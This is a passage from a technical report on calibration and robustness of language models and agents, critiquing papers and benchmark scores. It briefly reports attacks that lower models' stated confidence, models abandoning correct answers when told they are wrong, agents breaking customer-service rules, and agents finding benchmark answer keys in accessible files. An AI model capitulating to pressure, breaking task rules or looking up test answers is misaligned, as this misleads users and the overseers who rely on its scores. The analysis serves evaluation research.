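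If unstable answers are more often wrong, a system can reduce its confidence in them. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) propose a six-step method for doing this on questions with a fixed set of options. They first checked four models and found that accuracy was often above 80–90% on questions where misleading text rarely changed the answer, and dropped sharply as changes became more frequent.

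1. Ask the question normally, and record the answer and its confidence.
2. For each option that the model did not choose, add a misleading text in favour of that option, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is" followed by the option, and ask again. A question with three options needs two extra runs.
3. Compute a flip score. Each run that changed the answer contributes the confidence of the new answer, each run that kept it contributes 0, and the score is the average.
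4. Compute the confidence shift, which is the absolute difference between the original confidence and the mean confidence in the extra runs.
5. Combine the two into a stability score and rescale it to run from 0 to 10:

   stability = (1 − flip score) / (confidence shift + a tiny constant)

6. Multiply the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with stability:

   adjusted confidence = original confidence × 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (stability − a)))

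Jawad and Caragea choose the values of a and b that give the best Brier score on 200 questions with known answers. The method never changes the model's answers, so accuracy stays the same.

Suppose a model answers with confidence 0.90 and is then shown two misleading texts, one at a time. After the first it keeps its answer with confidence 0.80, and after the second it switches with confidence 0.70. The flip score is 0.70 / 2 = 0.35. The confidence shift is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, where 0.75 is the mean of the two later confidences. Stability before rescaling is (1 − 0.35) / 0.15, about 4.3. If the model had kept its answer both times with confidence 0.88, stability would have been 1 / 0.02 = 50, and the method would have kept more of the original confidence.

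Jawad and Caragea report that ECE fell from 23% to 7% on average. This is less impressive than it seems, because almost any method that lowers an overconfident model's confidences will improve ECE, even if it lowers them all by the same factor. AUROC is the better test here because scaling every confidence by the same factor leaves it unchanged. For Qwen3 8B, the only model with published AUROC figures, it rose on all four tasks: from 0.64 to 0.68, 0.70 to 0.78, 0.61 to 0.71 and 0.54 to 0.64. So the model's reactions to misleading text contained information about its errors that its token probabilities did not. Even so, an AUROC of 0.71 means that if you pair a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong one will have the higher confidence about three times in ten.

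The new method compares less favourably with temperature scaling, which divides a model's internal scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities and needs no extra runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, temperature scaling reduced average ECE from 0.152 to 0.074, while the new method reduced it to 0.041 to 0.045, depending on the style of misleading text. The Brier scores were nearly identical, at 0.182 for temperature scaling and 0.180 to 0.181 for the new method. With Qwen3 8B, temperature scaling only reduced ECE from 0.263 to 0.241. One well-chosen number can usually remove much more overconfidence than that, so this baseline looks weak.

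The method also did little to improve the calibration of stated confidence in the two commercial models. ECE went from 0.119 to between 0.109 and 0.122 for GPT-4o mini, and from 0.127 to between 0.123 and 0.130 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models gained much more when confidence was measured from token probabilities. However, they are old by now, and the open models in the study all have fewer than ten billion parameters. Jawad and Caragea leave open whether larger models resist such distractions, which would leave few flips to learn from.

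The formula can rate an answer that flips as more stable, and so more trustworthy, than one that holds. Suppose both misleading texts make the model switch, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.89 in the new answers. The flip score is very high, at 0.895, but confidence has moved by only 0.005, so stability is 0.105 / 0.005 = 21. A model that kept its answer both times but became less sure, at 0.80, would get a stability of only 10. This could be a particular problem for stated confidence, because a model may well state the same round number every time. Simply counting flips would avoid the problem.

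### Confidence when the input turns hostile

A deployer also needs to know how calibration changes on the altered inputs. *PARROT* seems to answer this, because Celebi and colleagues report ECE with and without the false claims. On the 698 questions where GPT-4 switched from a right answer to the claimed one, ECE fell from 0.102 to 0.044, which looks like an improvement.

That can't be calibration in the usual sense. All 698 later answers are wrong, so accuracy is zero and ECE should equal mean confidence. An ECE of 0.044 would mean that GPT-4 was about 4% confident in these answers, but Celebi and colleagues put its confidence in such answers at about 95%. The figures are consistent if the calculation counts whatever option the model chose as correct, since 1 − 0.956 = 0.044. Measured against the truth, ECE would be about 0.96. Celebi and colleagues do warn that the fall reflects overconfidence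 in wrong answers, but the number shouldn't appear in any comparison of calibration.

GPT-4's calibration and robustness failed together. The false claims cut its accuracy from 72% to 18%, while its confidence stayed high. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%, and the probability it gave to the right option fell by 0.01 on average.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) found that an attack's effect on stated confidence depends on what the attack targets. On inputs that other researchers had altered to make models answer wrongly, accuracy fell but stated confidence dropped by at most 5%. This resembles the most expensive case for the calibrated model in the earlier cost example, where errors increase but confidence stays the same.

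Attacks aimed at the confidence had larger effects. They lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers too. In a smaller test on two stronger models, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, average confidence fell by only 4 to 7 points, but 13% to 27% of the right answers changed. Low confidence on an altered input can therefore mean either that the model has become less accurate or that someone has lowered its stated confidence. If the confidence was lowered but the answer is still right, the only harm is an unnecessary review, although enough of those could exhaust the reviewers.

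### A theorem that doesn't hold

All of this evidence is statistical. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, try to prove a connection. They argue that a model should be unsure wherever small changes to the input alter its predictions, and they measure violations with a score:

score = sensitivity − λ × entropy

Sensitivity is the average difference between the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers before and after a change that preserves meaning. Entropy measures how spread out the original probabilities are. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and about 0.69 when two answers split it evenly. The user chooses the weight λ, which must be positive. A model with a high score gives most of the probability to one answer, but its probabilities shift easily when the input changes in ways that preserve meaning.

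The main theorem states that, for any input,

worst-case risk ≤ original risk + K × score + gap

Risk is the expected loss, and the worst case is taken over all permitted changes to the input. K is a constant that converts differences in probability into loss. It equals 1 if the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the difference between two sets of probabilities is measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The gap is zero if the model's original probabilities are correct. If the theorem were true, a low score would guarantee that no permitted rewording could do much damage.

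The proof correctly starts from the largest difference that any permitted change can cause, but then replaces it with the average difference. An average is never larger than the maximum, so this step tightens the bound without justification, although Hiremath and Hiremath describe the result as a looser bound. For example, a model might be certain of the right answer to a question and to nine of its ten rewordings, but split evenly between two answers on the tenth. The difference is 0.5 for the tenth rewording and 0 for the others, so sensitivity is 0.05. Entropy, original risk and the gap are all zero. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.5, but the theorem's upper bound is 0.05.

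The entropy term has a separate error, because the proof reverses an inequality before subtracting it. Suppose a model predicts the toss of a fair coin and always gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, however the question is worded. Its sensitivity is 0 and its entropy is 0.69, so with λ = 1 its score is −0.69. The theorem then bounds its worst-case risk at 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, although the actual risk is 0.5 and a risk can't be negative.

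Repairing both steps would still leave a problem with how risk is defined. Hiremath and Hiremath compute the expected loss from the model's own probabilities, so under simple error counting it equals 1 minus the confidence in the top answer. A model that is certain of a false answer therefore has a risk of zero. A bound on this risk would limit how much doubt the model expresses after rewording, but not how often it is wrong.

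The score is still useful for screening. It needs no answer key, so a deployer could compute it on live requests and pick out answers that are confident but sensitive to wording. However, the score is low for answers that are confident, stable and wrong, so it doesn't flag them. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that it misses inputs whose meaning changes while the answer doesn't, and they recommend using entropy alongside it. They also report that a model trained with their method predicted its errors better than agreement between repeated answers did (AUROC 0.74 against 0.66 on question answering). They identify neither the models nor the datasets, so it is hard to give this result much weight.

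A sound guarantee is possible if one starts from stronger facts. Suppose someone can prove that no change of a certain kind alters a model's answers or moves any confidence by more than d. Then, with the notation used earlier for the Brier score,

Brier score on changed inputs ≤ (1 / N) × Σ (|c − z| + d)²

The Brier score for the ten "varied" confidences in the earlier table can rise from 0.091 to at most 0.119 when d = 0.05. Researchers call such proven limits certified guarantees, and Obadinma and Zhu cite work by Emde and colleagues that applies them to attacks on confidence. With this kind of robustness, a model's calibration on changed inputs stays within a margin of its calibration on the original ones. It can't make a badly calibrated model well calibrated, and it holds only for the input changes that the proof covers.

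### Comparing one model with another

Within a single model, calibration and robustness are moderately linked, since answers that change easily are wrong more often and tend to come with too much confidence. This doesn't imply that robust models are better calibrated than brittle ones.

Calibration and robustness have no strict connection, because temperature scaling changes a model's confidences without changing its answers. In Jawad and Caragea's tests, it halved the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B. Any robustness score computed from the model's answers, such as accuracy retained or label agreement under perturbation, would be the same before and after scaling.

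Training for robustness doesn't reliably improve calibration either. For comparison, Qin and colleagues also trained image networks with a method that adds attacked images to the training data and lowers the network's target confidence on them. On CIFAR-10, ECE was 0.024, about the same as the 0.025 from ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.080, worse than the 0.061 from ordinary training.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) come closest to directly comparing calibration and robustness in recent language models. They gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and tested three separate replies to each answer: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!", and a request for a confidence from 1 to 100. In the confidence test, a model that stated x gained x points if its answer was right and lost x points if it was wrong. The last column of the table gives the points that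 a model with the same accuracy would get by always stating 100.

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" | Confidence points | Points for always stating 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 | 13,795 | 13,800 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 | 8,543 | 6,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 | 7,876 | 6,200 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 | −1,785 | −5,400 |

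The points mostly measure accuracy, and a model can earn more of them by overstating its confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70 earns 28 points on average and stating 100 earns 40. Saadat and Nemzer nevertheless call the points a calibration score and conclude that Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four models and very stable under both challenges, is also the best calibrated. Gemini's total is within five points of what it would have got by stating 100 every time. If that is roughly what it did, its ECE was about 0.155, and the model that best resisted "You are wrong!" was clearly overconfident. We can't tell from the total, because the points Gemini lost by stating less than 100 on right answers may have been offset by the points it saved by doing the same on wrong ones.

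GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored better than they would have by always stating a confidence of 100, which is possible only if they expressed more doubt in total about their wrong answers than about their right ones. They were also the only two models that abandoned many right answers. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 when asked whether it was sure, and Claude abandoned 93 when told it was wrong. If anything, this is evidence against calibration and robustness going together, but four models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

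The results also give a reason not to treat robustness as one quantity. Claude was steady under doubt but did very badly under contradiction, while GPT-5.2 did much worse under doubt. A deployer who tested only doubt would rank the two models in the opposite order from one who tested only contradiction.

There is no good evidence that a deployer can infer calibration from a robustness test, or the reverse. *PARROT* covers enough models to look for a correlation, but it has no usable calibration figure for each model. Agent benchmarks are more promising because they score both properties on the same systems. In the meantime, testers can save some effort by recording a confidence with every answer when they run perturbed inputs, so that the same run measures both retained accuracy and calibration on those inputs.

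## How do recent models and agents score?

Few studies measure calibration and robustness on the same recent systems. The main exception is by Rabanser and colleagues, whose capped ratio for retained accuracy appeared earlier in this report. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents that browse the web, work with files and serve customers. The scores are on Princeton's public website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

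Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose quickly over these two years while reliability improved only slightly. The scores support this, but much of the apparent progress in calibration comes from higher accuracy, and at least one of the robustness tests was mild.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and similar industries judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

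- Consistency (four metrics): whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take those actions in the same order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness (three metrics): how much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and paraphrased instructions.
- Predictability (three metrics): calibration, discrimination and the Brier score.
- Safety (two metrics): how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

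Each robustness metric is the fraction of accuracy retained, capped at 1. The predictability metrics are calibration (1 − ECE), discrimination (AUROC) and the Brier metric (1 − Brier score), so higher is better for all three.

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. The preprint's formula originally gave 0 mistakenly to every task with mixed results, so older figures for this metric are too low to compare with current ones.

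Overall reliability is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, but predictability is the Brier metric alone, which already reflects both calibration and discrimination.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Safety has its own formula:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

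Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because serious harm is too rare to lower an average much. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still get a high average. They prefer to treat any drop in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

Averaging safety into the overall reliability score would obscure how often Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, broke rules. Princeton reports that it broke a rule in 64% of cases on customer-service tasks, which gives it a safety score of 0.55. Its overall reliability on these tasks is 0.70, and adding safety as a fourth dimension with equal weight would lower that only to 0.66.

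Even the separate safety score can look reassuring when violations are fairly common. Princeton gives GPT-5.5 a safety score of 0.96 on the same tasks, although it broke a rule in about 6% of cases. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

### How the tests worked

The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and an answer is correct only if it matches the key. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the expected state. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found faults in the other 24.

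The protocol had six parts.

1. Run each task five times. Where a model allows it, set the temperature (which controls randomness in sampling) to zero, so that the remaining variation comes from sources such as server load and rounding.
2. Have GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, with the typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.
3. Make tools fail with probability 0.2 per call. The faults include time-outs, server errors and rate limits.
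4. Change formats without changing content, for instance by renaming database fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.
5. After each task, show the agent its own transcript and ask for a confidence from 0 to 100.
6. Have GPT-4o read the transcripts and look for broken rules.

The fifth step uses stated confidence because companies that rent a frontier model usually can't see its token probabilities. The results are therefore about the confidence that most deployers could get.

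### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

The table gives scores for seven of the models. The first figure in each cell is for GAIA and the second for τ-bench.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | AUROC | Retained under faults | Retained under paraphrase | Overall reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 12.9% / 20.5% | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.41 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 1.00 | 0.69 / 0.70 |
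| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 52.5% / 71.8% | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7% / 59.0% | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 33.2% / 60.3% | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76.2% / 82.1% | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.86 |
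| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% / 79.5% | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2% / 80.8% | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.84 / 0.86 |

From Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, average accuracy over the two benchmarks rose from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.85. These figures somewhat exaggerate how much less reliability improved than accuracy, because a very weak agent can already score 0.69 by failing consistently and keeping what little accuracy it has. It is fairer to compare how much of each shortfall disappeared. The failure rate fell by 76%, while the distance between reliability and a perfect score fell by 52%, so reliability still lags.

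About four-fifths of this rise in reliability came from predictability, which went from 0.43 to 0.81. Consistency and robustness each rose by only 0.05.

In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 models. Princeton mentions Claude Opus 4.8 as one it had not yet tested. There are no scores of this kind for models released after May 2026, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a newer model has the same profile.

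### How much of the calibration gain is just accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues find that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. But higher accuracy alone can make an overconfident model look better calibrated, as Yang and colleagues showed with their constant-confidence example. If a model always states a confidence of 100, its calibration score equals its accuracy.

Gemini 3.5 Flash gets almost exactly the calibration scores it would get by stating 100% confidence after every task, the same pattern that Gemini 3 Pro showed in Saadat and Nemzer's test. Princeton gives it 0.79 on GAIA, with 79.2% accuracy, and 0.81 on τ-bench, with 80.8% accuracy. Its AUROC is barely above guessing on both. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.63 on GAIA with only 46.7% accuracy, so it must have expressed some doubt, since always stating 100% would have scored about 0.47. From 2.5 Flash to 3.5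 Flash, the calibration score on GAIA rose by 0.16, but the model's confidence became less useful for finding errors.

GPT-5.5 is a better example of good calibration, with a calibration score of 0.88 on GAIA and 62.8% accuracy. Since ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, its mean confidence was at most about 0.75.

Claude models generally did best. Rabanser and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.5 as well calibrated on GAIA and say Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident there. These descriptions fit the top two rows of the GAIA table, which have calibration scores of 0.97 and 0.76. If the second row is Opus 4.7, it was right 73% of the time but its stated confidence averaged only about 49%. A company using it would pay for many unnecessary reviews.

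The scores on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA give little sign that testing calibration could replace testing robustness, or vice versa, though the page covers only 15 agents. Across those agents, the correlation between calibration and robustness, measured as accuracy retained under paraphrase, is 0.30. It drops to 0.06 without Claude 3 Haiku, which does badly on both. The correlation between calibration and accuracy is 0.77.

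### Which runs will fail?

Discrimination hasn't improved on GAIA. AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.57 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, from 0.75 to 0.72 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and from 0.80 to 0.76 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The newer models' confidence appears to match their overall success rate more closely, but it is no better at distinguishing the tasks they got right from the ones they got wrong.

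Rabanser and colleagues report general improvement on τ-bench, and suggest that the agent may be able to judge from the simulated customer's reactions whether it has succeeded. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on the benchmark, compared with the 0.57 Princeton reports for GPT-5.2. However, both newer Gemini models scored lower than their predecessors.

The τ-bench figures are also very noisy. The published percentages fit three runs per task better than the five in the protocol. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. Its AUROC therefore depends on about 16 failures. The standard error would be roughly 0.07 if all runs were independent, and it is probably larger because repeated runs of the same task are not. The rise from 0.57 to 0.72 could be partly due to chance. The fall of 0.20 on GAIA, which has over six times as many tasks,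 is much harder to explain by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether dropping an agent's least confident runs raises its accuracy. On GAIA, accuracy rose modestly for most models. On τ-bench, this worked no better for most models than dropping runs at random, so asking such an agent how sure it is wouldn't help a company choose which cases to review.

### Paraphrases hurt more than tool faults

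The 15 agents tested on GAIA retained an average of 0.97 of their accuracy under tool faults, 0.98 under changed formats and only 0.82 under paraphrase. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, a score of 0.88 means accuracy fell from about 79% to 70% when users wrote less carefully. Newer models tend to retain more accuracy under paraphrase. GPT-5.5 retained 0.91, while GPT-5.2 retained 0.73.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with broken tools but not with casual wording. They attribute the larger losses on GAIA to its open-web tasks, where a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different search. τ-bench allows few valid sequences of actions, so the same misreading does little harm there.

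Part of the contrast probably comes from how hard the two tests were. In the published pseudocode for fault injection, a failing call gets up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, before the agent sees any error. The chance that a call fails for good is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%. If the code works this way, an agent that makes 20 calls meets at least one such fault in only about a third of tasks. In that case, the scores near 1.00 are weak evidence that agents can handle a long outage.

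Some of the paraphrases may have been harder than intended. Rabanser and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to preserve all the information and discarded variants shorter than ten characters, but a paraphrase could still lose a detail such as the required units. GAIA's strict marking would then count an otherwise right answer as wrong. Other paraphrases made the task easier. One example in the paper replaces "the country where the Eiffel Tower is located" with France and its capital with Paris, which does part of the reasoning for the agent.

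### Wrong answer keys look like overconfidence

Faulty answer keys can make a calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right and states a confidence of 0.9 each time, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the keys mark 10 of its right answers wrong, its measured accuracy falls to 0.80 and its ECE rises to 0.10.

Princeton warns that 24 of the 50 tasks in the full τ-bench airline set have problems such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. For GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, Princeton measured 51.6% accuracy and a calibration score of 0.68 on all 50 tasks, compared with 67.7% and 0.81 on the 26 sound tasks. ECE fell by 0.13 and accuracy rose by 0.16, about as expected if the agent's confidence had barely changed. AUROC also rose, from 0.62 to 0.75, because confident right answers no longer counted as confident failures.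 The discarded tasks may also have been harder, so the wrong keys may not explain the whole difference.

Consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably on the sound tasks. This makes sense because both measures compare an agent with itself. An agent that fails a task every time because the answer key is wrong is still consistent, and it loses no accuracy when someone rewords the instruction.

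Leaked answers can make an agent seem better calibrated than it would be on fresh tasks, because an agent that has looked up an answer can be both certain and right. While preparing the final version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to and in online copies of the benchmark. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name. The current scores come from runs made after the team closed these routes.

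### How far to trust the scores

τ-bench and GAIA cover only a small part of what agents do, and results on one don't carry over well to the other. Princeton gives GPT-5.5 an overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench, second among the 15 agents, but 0.79 on GAIA, where it comes eighth. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, asked how the framework would extend to medicine, law and finance. Rabanser and colleagues accept the limitation and advise deployers to build tests from their own tasks.

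Each benchmark also used a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. This may have lowered some models' scores. GPT-5.2 got only 33% of GAIA tasks right, fewer than the older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its score of 0.62 under faults is far below every other agent's. A poor fit between model and scaffold seems a more likely cause than a uniquely fragile model. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test other scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

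They also acknowledge the ceiling effects in the fault and format tests, and want benchmarks that automatically generate new changes, such as database migrations and new tool versions.

The robustness ratio does not measure how accurate the agent was to begin with. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.98 for robustness on τ-bench, slightly above GPT-5.5, although it completes only a fifth of the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues designed the ratio this way to separate reliability from capability, and they want it reported alongside accuracy. This design is reasonable if the reader sees both numbers. A deployer who applies an accuracy floor first would rule out Claude 3 Haiku before considering its robustness.

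The predictability score isn't separated from accuracy in the same way. If a model always states 95% confidence, its Brier metric rises from 0.28 at 20% accuracy to 0.82 at 80% accuracy, even though it has learned nothing about its own errors. Since most of the measured gain in reliability came from this metric, reliability may be improving even more slowly than the headline figures suggest.

Weighting the dimensions equally also affects the results. The PREreview reviewer points out that harmful violations matter more in finance than uneven running costs do, and that the framework gives little guidance on adjusting the weights. GPT-5.5 is sixth on the average of both benchmarks, but would tie for first without consistency, which one might leave out for a tool whose users want varied ideas. The top six agents are within 0.03 of each other, so their order is likely to depend on the weights,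 which matters to anyone who sorts models into tiers by such a score. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that some subjectivity is unavoidable, but that they fixed the list of metrics before running any experiments. They also encourage users to reweight or drop dimensions.

Reliability engineers have a more basic objection. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of operating conditions, and evidence valid for the exact system in use. Changing the prompt, model or tools can invalidate that evidence. Average scores on GAIA don't meet this standard. Rabanser and colleagues agree that classical reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, but say that nobody can yet specify those conditions for general-purpose agents.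 They offer their metrics as a first step. The scores are therefore useful for comparing agents and finding weak points, but not for predicting how often an agent will fail in a particular company.

### What developers publish

Ideally, a company choosing a model would find calibration and robustness figures in the developer's report. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures for any of nine recent model families. These include open models such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, so commercial secrecy can't fully explain the gap. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did show how training on human feedback affected the model's calibration, but the company's later reports don't cover it.

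Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review appeared in September 2026, but the newest models it covers date from that spring, so it is not evidence about later reports.

Developers publish robustness results, but these may concern a different kind of robustness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports on prompt injection robustness, or resistance to instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. This matters for agents, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses when customers make typing errors. According to Anthropic, the card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes honesty tests that use factual questions and false premises. Such tests can show whether a model admits ignorance, but calculating an ECE from them also requires a recorded confidence for each answer.

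Most benchmarks could close the gap with little extra work. Rabanser and colleagues got confidence scores by asking the model one extra question per task. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every leaderboard to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method. They consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't show whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Gemini 3.5 Flash results suggest that leaderboards should report both, since the model's calibration scores look respectable when viewed without AUROC.

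## Can one score sort models into deployment tiers?

Princeton's tracker gives buyers many scores but no overall recommendation. Several research groups have tried to simplify the choice by combining calibration, robustness and related measures into one number, and one group also uses that number to assign deployment tiers. Such a score can be convenient for ranking models tested side by side, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much supervision a model needs.

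### The Composite Reliability Score

*Beyond Hallucinations* (Salla, Saravanan and Kota, 2026) builds its Composite Reliability Score from three parts. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

calibration = 1 − ECE / (largest ECE among the models tested), or 0 if this is negative

robustness = 1 − (average drop in accuracy / average original accuracy)

error detection = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5

The robustness part is accuracy retained. The error-detection part rescales AUROC so that guessing scores 0 instead of 0.5. The composite is a weighted average of the three parts, with equal weights unless the user chooses others.

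Salla and colleagues classify a model that scores 0.8 or more as highly reliable and fit for use with minimal supervision. They classify one that scores from 0.6 up to 0.8 as moderately reliable and fit for use with human oversight. They consider a model with a lower score unsuitable where safety is critical. They don't derive these cut-offs from error rates or costs.

The researchers tested ten open models on five sets of questions covering trivia, web searches, reading comprehension, medicine and school science. To measure robustness, they altered the questions in three ways: swapping letters in 5% of the tokens, translating the text into German and back, and replacing important words with synonyms chosen to mislead the model. The synonym replacements lowered performance the most, by an average of 11.2%.

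The study tested two measures of uncertainty for error detection. The first was how much a model's probabilities varied over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off, and the second was how much they varied between three versions of the model trained from different random starting points. The second worked better for all ten models, so every published AUROC uses it. Most deployers couldn't use it, because they get only one trained version. A deployed system also needs a single confidence score that is both calibrated and good at separating errors from correct outputs, but the composite takes its calibration from one signal and its error detection from another.

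### The published scores don't add up

The table gives the published parts and scores, followed by two recalculations. The first is a plain average of the published parts. The second applies the stated formulas to the published ECE and AUROC figures but keeps the published robustness values, because the original accuracies aren't available.

| Model | Calibration | Robustness | Error detection | Published score | Average of parts | From stated formulas |
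| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
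| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The top seven published scores are the averages of their three parts, but the bottom three are too high. Mistral-7B's score should be 0.58 instead of 0.63, which moves it from "use with oversight" to the lowest tier. A different choice of weights can't explain the other two scores, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest part. Falcon-7B's published 0.52 and LLaMA-3-7B's 0.57 are each higher than all three of the model's parts.

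A bigger problem is that Mistral-8x22B's calibration value doesn't match the stated formula. Mistral-8x22B has the lowest ECE, 0.031, and Falcon-7B has the highest, 0.062, so the formula gives Mistral-8x22B a value of 1 − 0.031/0.062 = 0.50, but the table has 0.91.

Salla and colleagues say that they computed the composite after correcting the models' confidences, for instance with temperature scaling, but this doesn't explain the gap. Their best correction lowers Mistral-8x22B's ECE to 0.025, which raises its calibration value only to 0.60. The same correction would raise Falcon-7B's value to 0.16, but its published value is 0.

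Min-max scaling fits better. It gives the best model 1, the worst 0 and the others their relative position in between. Applied to the published ECEs, it exactly reproduces the calibration scores of 0.16 for LLaMA-3-7B and 0 for Falcon-7B, but it gives Mistral-8x22B 1.00 instead of 0.91. Salla and colleagues may have scaled each question set separately, which would explain the 0.91 if Mistral-8x22B wasn't the best on all five, but this is a guess. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indexes that rank countries, warns that min-max scaling can exaggerate differences when the original values are close together. Here a gap of about three percentage points in ECE becomes a gap of 0.91 in the calibration column.

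The robustness values are also hard to reconcile with the text, which puts the accuracy loss for Mistral-8x22B and DeepSeek R1 at 6–7%. If that is a share of their original accuracy, their robustness should be about 0.93, not the published 0.78 and 0.76. If it means percentage points, their original accuracy must have been about 30%. Salla and colleagues publish no original accuracies, so readers can't tell which is meant or apply an accuracy floor.

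With the stated formulas, no model reaches 0.8, and half fall below 0.6. Mistral-8x22B scores only 0.77 even with the most favourable reading of each part (0.60 for calibration, 0.94 for robustness and 0.76 for error detection). The paper rates only one model fit for minimal supervision, and that rating appears to depend on an undocumented step in the calculation.

### A worse competitor raises everyone's score

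The formula would be flawed even with correct arithmetic, because its calibration part compares each model with the worst one tested. A model's tier therefore depends on which other models are in the study.

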